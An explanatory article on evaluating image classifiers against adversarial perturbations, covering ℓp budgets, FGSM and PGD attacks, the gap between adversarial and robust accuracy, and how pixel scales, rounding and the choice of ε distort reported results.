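# Measuring how a classifier's accuracy falls as an adversarial perturbation grows

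## The attack, the budget and the two accuracies

An image classifier is a model that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It is usually judged by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A classifier with high accuracy can still mislabel nearly every image once someone who knows the model alters the pixels slightly. To measure this weakness, an evaluator fixes a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the largest change an attack may make to an image, then attacks every test image within that budget and computes accuracy again. Repeating this for several values of ε shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows.

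In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered images adversarial examples. They reduced accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 0% with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under a chosen perturbation.

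### The classifier and the threat model

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes an image as a list x of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. The network computes a raw score (a logit) for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability.

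An adversarial example for x is then an image x′ within ε of x that the classifier gets wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues use this definition in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and note that papers differ on whether the classifier must also classify x correctly.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the usual evaluation under a norm bound, the attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular label. The attack is also white-box, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. The attacker may change only the pixels of the test image, by at most ε in that norm. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack because it happens after training and does not change the training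 data.

Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge by arguing that a model which withstands such an attacker also withstands one with less knowledge, while the reverse does not hold. They are more guarded about the norm bound, which they call highly limited as a picture of real threats. They defend it by arguing that a model which fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

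### Four ways to measure the size of a change

Write δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, with one entry δᵢ for each pixel value. Four norms are in common use. Take δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0) on an image of four pixels:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, here 0.2.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), here about 0.245.
- ℓ1 is the total change, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, here 0.4.
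- ℓ0 is the number of values that differ at all, here 3. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three channels change.)

The images within ε of x form the ε-ball around x. Under ℓ∞ this ball is a box, because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can change by 0.1 each, for a total ℓ1 change of 78.4. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only with its norm and pixel scale. For example, a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is the same as 8/255 on a scale of 0 to 1.

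### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an ℓ∞ attack that needs only one gradient.

1. Compute the loss L(x, y) for the image x and its true label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to y, so a high loss means little confidence in the right answer.
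2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel by ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).
4. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range back to the nearest valid value.

The sign comes from maximising a linear approximation to the loss near x. If g is the gradient at x, then δ changes this approximation by Σ gᵢδᵢ. No entry of δ may exceed ε in size, so the increase is largest when each pixel changes by the full ε, with the same sign as gᵢ, however small gᵢ is.

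### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier this reasoning is exact, and one can do the whole attack on paper. Let the score be s(x) = w · x with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5), and let the classifier answer "positive" when the score is above zero. Take four test images whose true class is positive. To lower the score, the attack subtracts ε from each pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to each pixel with a negative weight. The score then falls by

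ε · (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 5ε,

which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁.

| Image | Pixel values | Score at ε = 0 | Lowest score at ε = 0.1 | Lowest score at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.95 |
| C | (0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.125 |
| D | (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.55 |
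| Correct | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Image B has the smallest margin (its score above zero), so the classifier gets it wrong first, once ε reaches 0.3 / 5 = 0.06. It gets image A wrong at 1.0 / 5 = 0.2. Image C has the same score as A, but the classifier gets it right until ε reaches about 0.22, because C's third pixel is already 0 and cannot get any darker. Clipping removes that pixel's contribution to the attack, so C's score falls by 4.5ε instead of 5ε. The classifier got image D wrong even before the attack.

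With four pixels, the attack needs a fairly visible change. Real images have many more pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the fall in the classifier's score grows with their number. If n weights have average size m, the score falls by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. Goodfellow's team trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier of this type, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

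The best pixels to change depend on the norm. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best to put the whole perturbation on the pixel with the largest weight, which gives a fall of only 2ε in the example above. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern with detectors of malicious PDF files, where the budget was the number of keywords the attacker could add. Against a linear detector, their attack repeatedly added the keyword with the largest weight until it reached the cap for that keyword, then moved to the keyword with the next largest weight.

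### Projected gradient descent

A gradient taken at x can be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε, because deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were close enough to linear for FGSM to work, and it often does. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

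The remedy is to take smaller steps and look at the gradient again after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, called this the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from random starting points under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). (The attack climbs the loss; the "descent" is on its negative.) For an ℓ∞ budget:

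1. Pick a random point in the ε-ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the ε-ball: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest value that is within ε.
5. Clip to valid pixel values.
6. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of steps. Then, if time allows, start again from a new random point, and count the image as lost if any of the runs ends in a wrong label.

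Kurakin and colleagues combine the projection and the clipping in one formula. For a pixel of 250 on the 0-to-255 scale and ε = 8, the formula keeps the result between 242 and 255. Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε.

The attack needs enough steps to reach the edge of the ball. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. The random starts guard against an unlucky path. In their experiments, 100,000 starts around a single image led to many different local peaks of the loss, all nearly the same height. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but allowed that higher, isolated peaks might exist.

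### Clean, adversarial and robust accuracy

Three quantities need to be kept apart, all of them shares of the same N test images.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images with C(x) = y.
- Adversarial accuracy at ε is the share with C(x′) = y, where x′ is the image that a particular attack returned within the budget.
- Robust accuracy at ε is the share with C(x + δ) = y for every valid perturbation δ of size at most ε.

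Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Leaving an image unchanged is within any budget, so an image the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error. Adversarial accuracy is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a classifier that is right everywhere in an image's ε-ball is right about whatever image the attack returns. The two accuracies are equal only if the attack finds a misclassified image in every ε-ball that contains one.

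The four-pixel example shows the gap between adversarial and robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1 the robust accuracy is 2 of 4. If a weak attack with the same ℓ∞ budget changes only the first pixel, by 0.1, every score falls by 0.2. Image B's score ends at 0.1, so the classifier still gets it right. The adversarial accuracy is then 3 of 4, the same as the clean accuracy. The model seems unaffected, although a stronger attack within the same budget would make it misclassify one more image.

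### Why nobody simply computes the worst case

Trying every image in the ball is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so the number of candidates has more than 3,700 digits.

Cleverer methods exploit the structure of the network. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear, and linear programming, a fast, standard technique, settles the question for that case. But n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm has a manageable running time on every instance. Their proof had a subtle flaw, which later work repaired, according to *Revisiting Differential Verification*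 (2024). *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the hardness result for ReLU networks as a theorem, and adds that the problem reduces to linear programming when the activation functions return their input unchanged, which is why the linear example was easy.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and exact verification can still be feasible for small networks. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, because many of the on-off choices did not matter. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, points out that exact methods do not scale to large image models. Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often far too low. Most evaluators therefore attack the model and report the resulting upper bound on robust accuracy.

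### What a failed attack does to the number

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on a given image, because it produces a perturbed version within the ball that the model misclassifies. If the attack fails, either the ball contains no such version or the attack missed it. Both cases are counted as correct answers, so each miss inflates the measured accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model against several attacks at the same budget, ε = 8. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. An evaluator who stopped at FGSM would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least ten points, since 45.8% is also an upper bound.

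The error can be much larger. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried. In PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues in 2013, neural networks had seemed much harder to evade than other detectors. The researchers traced this to flat regions where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled, a case of what is now called gradient masking. When they added a term that pulled the attack towards legitimate files, evasion became far more successful. *RobustBench* now uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to reduce the chance of missing adversarial examples in this way.

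### Where the measurement came from

The early papers reported different measures. Biggio and colleagues plotted the share of malicious files that got past the detector for budgets from 0 to 50 added keywords. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always got past linear detectors. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest distortion that fools the network (a minimum-norm attack) and reported its average size. Goodfellow and colleagues reported the error rate at a single ε per dataset, for instance 89.4% on MNIST at ε = 0.25 for a network without special training.

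Kurakin and colleagues attacked all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ε from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and fell almost to zero by ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM below ε = 48, but its effect stopped growing beyond that.

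## What ε means on different pixel scales

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked digits with an ε of 0.25, while Kurakin and colleagues attacked photographs with ε values from 2 to 128. The two teams measured pixels on different scales, and 0.25 on the first scale is about 64 on the second. An evaluator who copies ε from one scale to another without converting it runs a different attack, and readers can't detect the mistake from the accuracy figure.

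### The four scales

Most image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, and a step of 1 on this scale is one level. A preprocessing step usually rescales these integers before they reach the network, and the method varies between networks, as Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) explain in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*. Some methods divide by 255, which gives values from 0 to 1. Others give a range from −1 to 1, or standardise each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives values within about −3 to 3.

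The table shows a budget of 8/255 on all four scales, along with a raw pixel of 100 that the attack raises by the full budget. The last row uses the usual mean (0.485) and standard deviation (0.229) of ImageNet's red channel.

| Scale | Value of a raw pixel p | One level | Budget of 8/255 | Pixel of 100, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | p | 1 | 8 | 100 → 108 |
| 0 to 1 | p/255 | 0.0039 | 0.0314 | 0.392 → 0.424 |
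| −1 to 1 | p/127.5 − 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0627 | −0.216 → −0.153 |
| Standardised | (p/255 − 0.485)/0.229 | 0.0171 | 0.1370 | −0.405 → −0.268 |

The budget ε limits the difference between two pixel values, so any constant subtracted in preprocessing cancels out and only the divisor matters. A budget of ε on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 255ε on raw pixels, 2ε on the −1-to-1 scale, and ε/σ on inputs standardised with standard deviation σ. Standardised inputs need a separate budget for each channel. ImageNet's usual standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue, so 8/255 becomes 0.137, 0.140 and 0.139.

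Papers write the same perturbation budget in several ways. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) gives it as ε = 8 and states that colour values run from 0 to 255. If ε is written as a fraction with denominator 255, such as 8/255, the images are usually on the 0-to-1 scale.

### A budget applied on the wrong scale

The usual mistake is to standardise the images, pass them to the attack and set ε to 8/255. The attack can then change standardised values by up to 0.0314. In the red channel, that is 0.0314 × 0.229 = 0.0072 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the evaluator reports a budget of 8/255 when the attack had only about 1.8/255. The same mistake with images on the −1-to-1 scale halves the budget to 4/255.

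A smaller budget either leaves robust accuracy the same or raises it, so it can make the model look more robust than it is. At ε = 0.25, the linear classifier from the previous section gets none of its four images right. If it standardised its inputs with a deviation of 0.229 and the evaluator applied the 0.25 after this step, the pixels would move by only 0.057. Image B, the easiest to attack, needs a perturbation of 0.06, so the measured accuracy would be 3 of 4, the same as the clean accuracy. On the −1-to-1 scale, the real budget would be 0.125 and the measured accuracy 2 of 4. If the evaluator makes this mistake at every ε, the accuracy-perturbation curve stretches to the right by a factor of 4.4 for the standardised inputs and 2 for the −1-to-1 scale.

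The opposite mistake is easier to notice. With ε = 8 on images that run from 0 to 1, the attack can turn any image into any other, and accuracy immediately falls to about zero. An evaluator will probably investigate that result, but is less likely to question one in which the model holds up rather well.

Measuring the finished perturbation in raw pixels catches both mistakes:

1. Keep the original image and the image that the attack returned.
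2. Undo the preprocessing on both. For standardised inputs, multiply by the deviation, add the mean and multiply by 255.
3. Take the largest absolute difference between the two images, and repeat this over the test set.

For an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, the largest pixel difference should be 8, within floating-point error. If it is about 1.8, the attack treated standardised inputs as if they ran from 0 to 1. If it is 4, the inputs ran from −1 to 1. A value between these may only mean that the attack took too few steps to reach the edge of the ball. A value clearly above 8 suggests a fault in the projection or the clipping.

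Treating the preprocessing as the first layer of the model is safer still. The attack then works on ordinary pixels, and the gradient passes through the rescaling automatically. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) do this in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* and describe every attack on the 0-to-255 scale. The RobustBench quick start (copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms) evaluates CIFAR-10 models with `eps=8/255`, which fits images on the 0-to-1 scale. An evaluator who uses that setting with standardised images makes the mistake described above.

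### 0.031 and 8/255

Many CIFAR-10 results use a budget of 0.031, where others use 8/255. The value 0.031 looks like 8/255 rounded to three decimal places and is slightly smaller, at 7.905/255. If the attacked image has to be an ordinary 8-bit file, each value can change only by whole levels, so 0.031 allows a change of up to seven levels and 8/255 allows up to eight. Rounding a change of 7.905 levels to the nearest whole level gives 8, which is over the 0.031 budget.

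The best-known source of the 0.031 is probably *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), the paper on TRADES, a training method for robust models. Zhang's team trained and attacked their CIFAR-10 models at this budget. Their comparison table lists four earlier defences that other researchers had broken at 0.031, and a fifth broken at 0.015 (3.8 levels). The table gives Mądry and colleagues' model an adversarial accuracy of 47.04% under 20 steps of PGD, whereas Mądry's team had reported 45.8% for 20 steps at ε = 8.

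Mądry's model lost 41.5 points of accuracy over eight levels, or about five points per level. If accuracy fell in a straight line, the missing tenth of a level in the budget would account for about half a point, less than half of the gap. Zhang's team also chose their own step size, 0.003, which may explain some of the rest. With real-valued pixels, then, the difference between 0.031 and 8/255 is small, though large enough to reorder two models with similar accuracy. With whole levels, the attack loses a full level, or about five points by the same rough estimate.

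A single ranking can include both budgets. According to a copy of the AutoAttack documentation on Ecosyste.ms, AutoAttack's list of CIFAR-10 models uses 8/255 except for the starred entries, which use 0.031 because the original papers did.

### What rounding does to an attack

Attacks usually compute with real numbers, so the pixel values they return must be rounded to integers before they can be saved in an ordinary image file. Bonnet and colleagues examined 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer-vision conferences and found that 88% produced real-valued output. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that many papers measure the perturbation after rounding to integers, but that some do not mention whether they round.

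The effect of rounding is easy to work out for FGSM, because every pixel moves by exactly ε unless it hits the end of the range. If ε is below half a level, rounding restores the original image. If ε is between half a level and one level, rounding increases every change to a full level, exceeding the attack's budget. If ε is a whole number of levels, rounding has no effect.

Other attacks spread their changes unevenly. Bonnet's team modelled this case with a perturbation of fixed length in a random direction. Rounding a large perturbation adds an error that averages 1/12 of a squared level per pixel value, so the perturbation grows slightly. Rounding a small one shrinks it, because most of its entries are less than half a level and round to zero. For ImageNet-sized images, rounding switches from shrinking the perturbation to enlarging it at a mean squared change of about 0.08, or a typical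 change of 0.28 levels. Strong minimum-norm attacks on ordinary networks produce perturbations of around this size.

The researchers also saved some attacked images as PNG files. They attacked four photographs on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on a robust version of it, and only one of the eight files still fooled its network. One of the files that failed, from the robust network, had a typical change of almost 10 levels. A minimum-norm attack stops as soon as the label changes, so even when the perturbation is that large, the small disturbance from rounding can be enough to change the label back.

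A fixed-budget attack keeps raising the loss after it crosses the decision boundary and usually ends some way past it, so rounding should undo fewer of its successes. The results of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, are consistent with this. They attacked an Inception-v3 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the share of all attacked images that the network mislabelled after rounding. The share was 98.21% for PGD but only 24.08% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for small perturbations. When they cut off the decimals instead of rounding, the share for Carlini and Wagner's attack rose to 88.64%. This can happen because cutting off decimals enlarges some small changes. If an attack lowers a pixel from 100 to 99.7, for example, the value becomes 99, and a decrease of 0.3 becomes a whole level.

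*DMS* lists PGD's budget as 0.3 without giving the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the budget is about 76 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. If the inputs were standardised with a standard deviation of 0.229, it is about 18 levels. It is almost certainly not 0.3 of a level, because rounding would have erased the attack. Readers cannot tell whether the budget is 76 levels or 18, so they cannot compare the result with one at 8/255.

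Attackers can recover most of the success they lose to rounding. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images and, when that made an attack fail, searched nearby integer images by changing one pixel value at a time. The search never failed, and their published success rates account for the rounding. Bonnet's team chose whether to round each value up or down by weighing the gradient against the size of the change, and recovered almost all of the success the attacks had without rounding.

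Rounding during the attack also helps. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, compared ways of rounding in a minimum-norm attack on ImageNet, each with a success rate of 1.00. The average ℓ2 distortion was 1.43 when they rounded once at the end and 0.32 when they rounded after every step, because later steps could then correct the rounding error. It fell to 0.28 when they also adjusted the length of each step. At Inception-v3's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, a distortion of 0.28 is equivalent to changing about one value in fifty by a single level.

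Eight-bit storage is therefore a weak defence, and even much coarser rounding can fail to stop an attack. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests a method that reduces images to a few levels and passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. With 20 levels, the perturbation remained practically intact, although evenly spaced levels would be about 13 apart on the 0–255 scale. Reducing images to six levels only partly disrupted the perturbation, and in several examples the classifier still gave the adversarial label.

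Bonnet and colleagues argue that adversarial images should have integer pixel values, because an attacker outside the system can only submit an image file. They add that a check for non-integer pixels would block most published attacks. Evaluating without rounding gives a more cautious figure, because the real-valued ε-ball contains every 8-bit image within the budget. Robust accuracy over the whole ball is therefore never higher than robust accuracy over those images. But a successful real-valued attack does not prove that a file exists which would fool the model. To show that, the evaluator has to save the image, reload it, check the label and measure its difference from the original.

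### Clipping, resizing and compression

An attack has to clip pixel values to the valid range of the scale it works on. Correct clipping can only make the perturbation smaller. ImageNet's standardised red channel runs from −2.12 to 2.25, so code that clips it to the range 0 to 1 forces every raw red value into the interval from 124 to 182, which badly distorts the image at any ε. Running the attack at ε = 0 exposes this fault, because the accuracy will probably be far below the clean accuracy when the two should be equal.

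Many classifiers also crop and resize the image, and the budget can apply before or after that step. Bonnet and colleagues argue for applying it before, since an outside attacker has no access to the resized image. Attacking the resized image is simpler, and the measured robustness is then that of the network alone.

Whether ε is measured before or after resizing matters more under some norms than others. Suppose that resizing replaces each block of two by two pixels with its average. If no original value changed by more than 8 levels, no average does either, so an ℓ∞ budget still holds after resizing, but the ℓ2 length of the perturbation falls by at least half. Resizing methods that use negative weights can push a change slightly above the original ℓ∞ budget. An attack on the full-size image must take its gradient through the resizing, or much of the perturbation may average out.

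JPEG compression also changes pixel values. If an attacker saves a perturbed image as a JPEG, the decoded image may differ from the original by more than ε, or the perturbation may no longer work. If the budget limits what the attacker submits, the evaluator should measure the difference between the decoded image and the original. If the system under test compresses the image, compression is part of preprocessing, and the budget applies to the image before it is compressed.

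### From one norm to another

A budget in one norm implies limits in the others. If an image has d values and none changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most ε√d. FGSM reaches this maximum when no pixel hits the end of its range, because each value then changes by exactly ε and the squared changes sum to dε².

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. A 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet has d = 150,528, and changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1. The ImageNet perturbation is about 3.5 times as long, although it changes each value by half as much.

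No single value can change by more than the perturbation's ℓ2 length, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains the ℓ2 ball of radius ε. It also lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d. For CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is therefore no higher than at an ℓ2 budget of 0.031 and no lower than at 1.74. These limits are too far apart to convert a result from one norm into the other. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attack could change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 levels, or a single value by 127.

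One can compare ℓ2 budgets between image sizes by dividing out the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, use the mean squared error ε²/d, where ε is the ℓ2 budget and d the dimension. Its square root is the typical change per value. If a perturbation changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget, this square root equals that budget at every image size. They shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and attacked classifiers at each one. The larger the images, the smaller the mean squared error the attacks needed for a given success rate, so even after this correction the same budget is a harder test on larger images.

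## Choosing the range of ε

Most published results on each common dataset use one of a few values of ε, so a new evaluation normally has to include those values. It also needs smaller values to show where accuracy starts to fall, and larger ones to show it reaching zero.

### The reference budgets

The table lists the reference budgets on the 0-to-1 scale. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values as the standard ones for AutoAttack. The MNIST value comes from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), which lists the claimed robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model at that budget. The last column shows how many levels each pixel value moves if an attack spreads the whole budget evenly over the image (224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet).

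| Dataset | Norm | Reference budget | Levels per value, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 12 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ1 | 40 | 0.07 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 |

An ℓ1 attack usually concentrates its changes on a few values. With a budget of 12, it can change 12 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1, and with a budget of 40, it can do the same to 40 of an ImageNet image's 150,528 values. The table has no ℓ0 budget because AutoAttack does not cover that norm.

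The ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 and MNIST go back to Mądry and colleagues. They wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture which images look alike to people, and they used the ℓ∞ ball because earlier work had treated it as a natural choice. They also publicly challenged other researchers to attack their two models, which they released. According to Croce and colleagues, testing new ℓ∞ attacks on these models and on those of Zhang's team then became common practice. This probably helped to fix the budgets, since attacks on the same model are comparable only at the same ε.

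The origins of the other values are less clear. Croce and colleagues adopted 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet when they built RobustBench. They describe their thresholds as established in the literature and chosen so that an image's true label stays the same. Scionis and colleagues give no reason for the ℓ1 budgets or for 3.0 on ImageNet, and they call the use of a single ε arbitrary. Some earlier ImageNet budgets were much larger. Brendel's team lists a 2018 defence, tested on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with a claimed accuracy of 27.9% at 16/255, four times today's reference budget. Its accuracy was 0.6% in an outside evaluation.

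*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) cites papers in which MNIST results typically use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 or 0.3, and CIFAR-10 results use 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. The CIFAR-10 budgets are whole numbers of colour levels because the images have 8-bit colour. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reason for choosing these sizes.

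They also surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results at a single threshold and five at a handful. The remaining five covered a wide range, but in four of them the range came from the method itself. Three of those four analysed randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a radius within which the label provably cannot change. The fourth derived an error bound as a function of ε. Only the fifth paper measured a full curve by attacking ordinary, non-random models.

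Measuring accuracy at a single value of ε is a problem because the ranking of two models can change with ε. A single measurement also doesn't show where the accuracy was lost. If a model's accuracy is 50% at ε = 8/255, most of the drop may have occurred by 2/255 or only just below 8/255.

### Visibility and the true label

The largest meaningful ε depends on what the limit is supposed to guarantee. One possible requirement is that people should not notice the change. After testing values of ε up to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues limited all their later experiments to an ε of 16 or less. Their reasons were that people perceive such perturbations as slight noise, if at all, and that the attacks already cause many errors within that limit.

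The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the attack. Kurakin's team found that, at large budgets, their iterative attacks made finer changes than FGSM and left the image recognisable. The budget therefore limits how visible a perturbation can be, but a given attack may produce one that is much less visible.

A weaker requirement is that the perturbation should not change the true label, even if people can see that someone has altered the image. MNIST's budget of 0.3 only makes sense under this requirement, because it can turn a digit's black background a clearly visible grey. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under noise of that size. On CIFAR-10, they say, noise of 0.2 (51 levels) makes most images completely unrecognisable, so MNIST's budget would be far too large for that dataset.

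Robust accuracy is meaningful only while ε is too small for the perturbation to change an image's true label. If ε is large enough for an attack to turn a 4 into a clear 9, a classifier that answers "9" is correct about the perturbed image, but the evaluation records an error. Beyond that point, lower accuracy no longer indicates a worse classifier.

An evaluator therefore needs two upper limits on ε. Results that support a claim about robustness should stop where labels become doubtful. Croce and colleagues list excessively large perturbations among the known shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. The curve should continue much further, to test whether the attack works. Carlini and colleagues advise extending it until accuracy reaches 0%, because any attack with an unlimited budget can succeed by replacing the image with one from another class.

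### The distance between classes

Risse's team argues that the dataset should determine which perturbations count as small. They measured the distance from an image to the nearest image of a different class, which they call the inter-class distance. If an attack can change an image by that distance, it can turn one test image into another with a different true label, and no classifier can label both correctly under attack.

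The conflict begins at half that distance. If a cat image and a dog image differ by at most 0.27 in every pixel value, their average is within 0.135 of each. The classifier can give this average only one label, so at ε = 0.135 it must be wrong somewhere in the ball around the cat or the ball around the dog. The table shows the smallest ℓ∞ distances that Risse and colleagues found, along with half of each distance, converted to levels.

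| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes (ℓ∞) | Half the distance, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 |

A budget of 0.3 is feasible on MNIST because turning one digit into another requires changing at least one pixel from almost black to almost white, or the reverse. On traffic signs, the same budget would be about four times the distance between the closest signs. Even CIFAR-10's budget of 8/255 would be just below the traffic-sign limit of about 9/255. Evaluators should therefore measure these distances in a new dataset before borrowing a budget from an old one.

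The same calculation gives a rough check on the three CIFAR-10 budgets. The smallest distances between classes are 3.61 in ℓ2 and 130.77 in ℓ1, so the limits are about 1.8 and 65. The reference budgets are 23% of the limit under ℓ∞, 28% under ℓ2 and 18% under ℓ1. They are about equally conservative by this measure, although nobody seems to have chosen them this way. MNIST's budget of 0.3 is much closer to its limit, at 68%.

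However, the distance between classes is a loose upper limit on ε. CIFAR-10 images become hard to recognise at ε = 0.2, which is still less than the distance between the closest two images from different classes. A small perturbation may also change what an image shows without turning it into another image in the dataset.

The smallest distance also depends on the sample. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images for most datasets and removed duplicates and corrupted images. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, so the true limit may be lower. A conflict between two images out of 10,000 rules out a perfect score but hardly affects accuracy, so the curve may stay high well beyond that limit if most images have no close neighbour in another class.

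For ℓ2 on MNIST, Carlini and colleagues use the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label, rather than the smallest such distance. This median is less than 9, so if a defence is reported to withstand a larger median perturbation, its evaluation must contain an error.

### Why no classifier beats guessing at 0.5

Carlini and colleagues also give an upper limit on ε that does not depend on the dataset. On the 0-to-1 scale, every pixel value is within 0.5 of 0.5, so an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same uniform grey picture.

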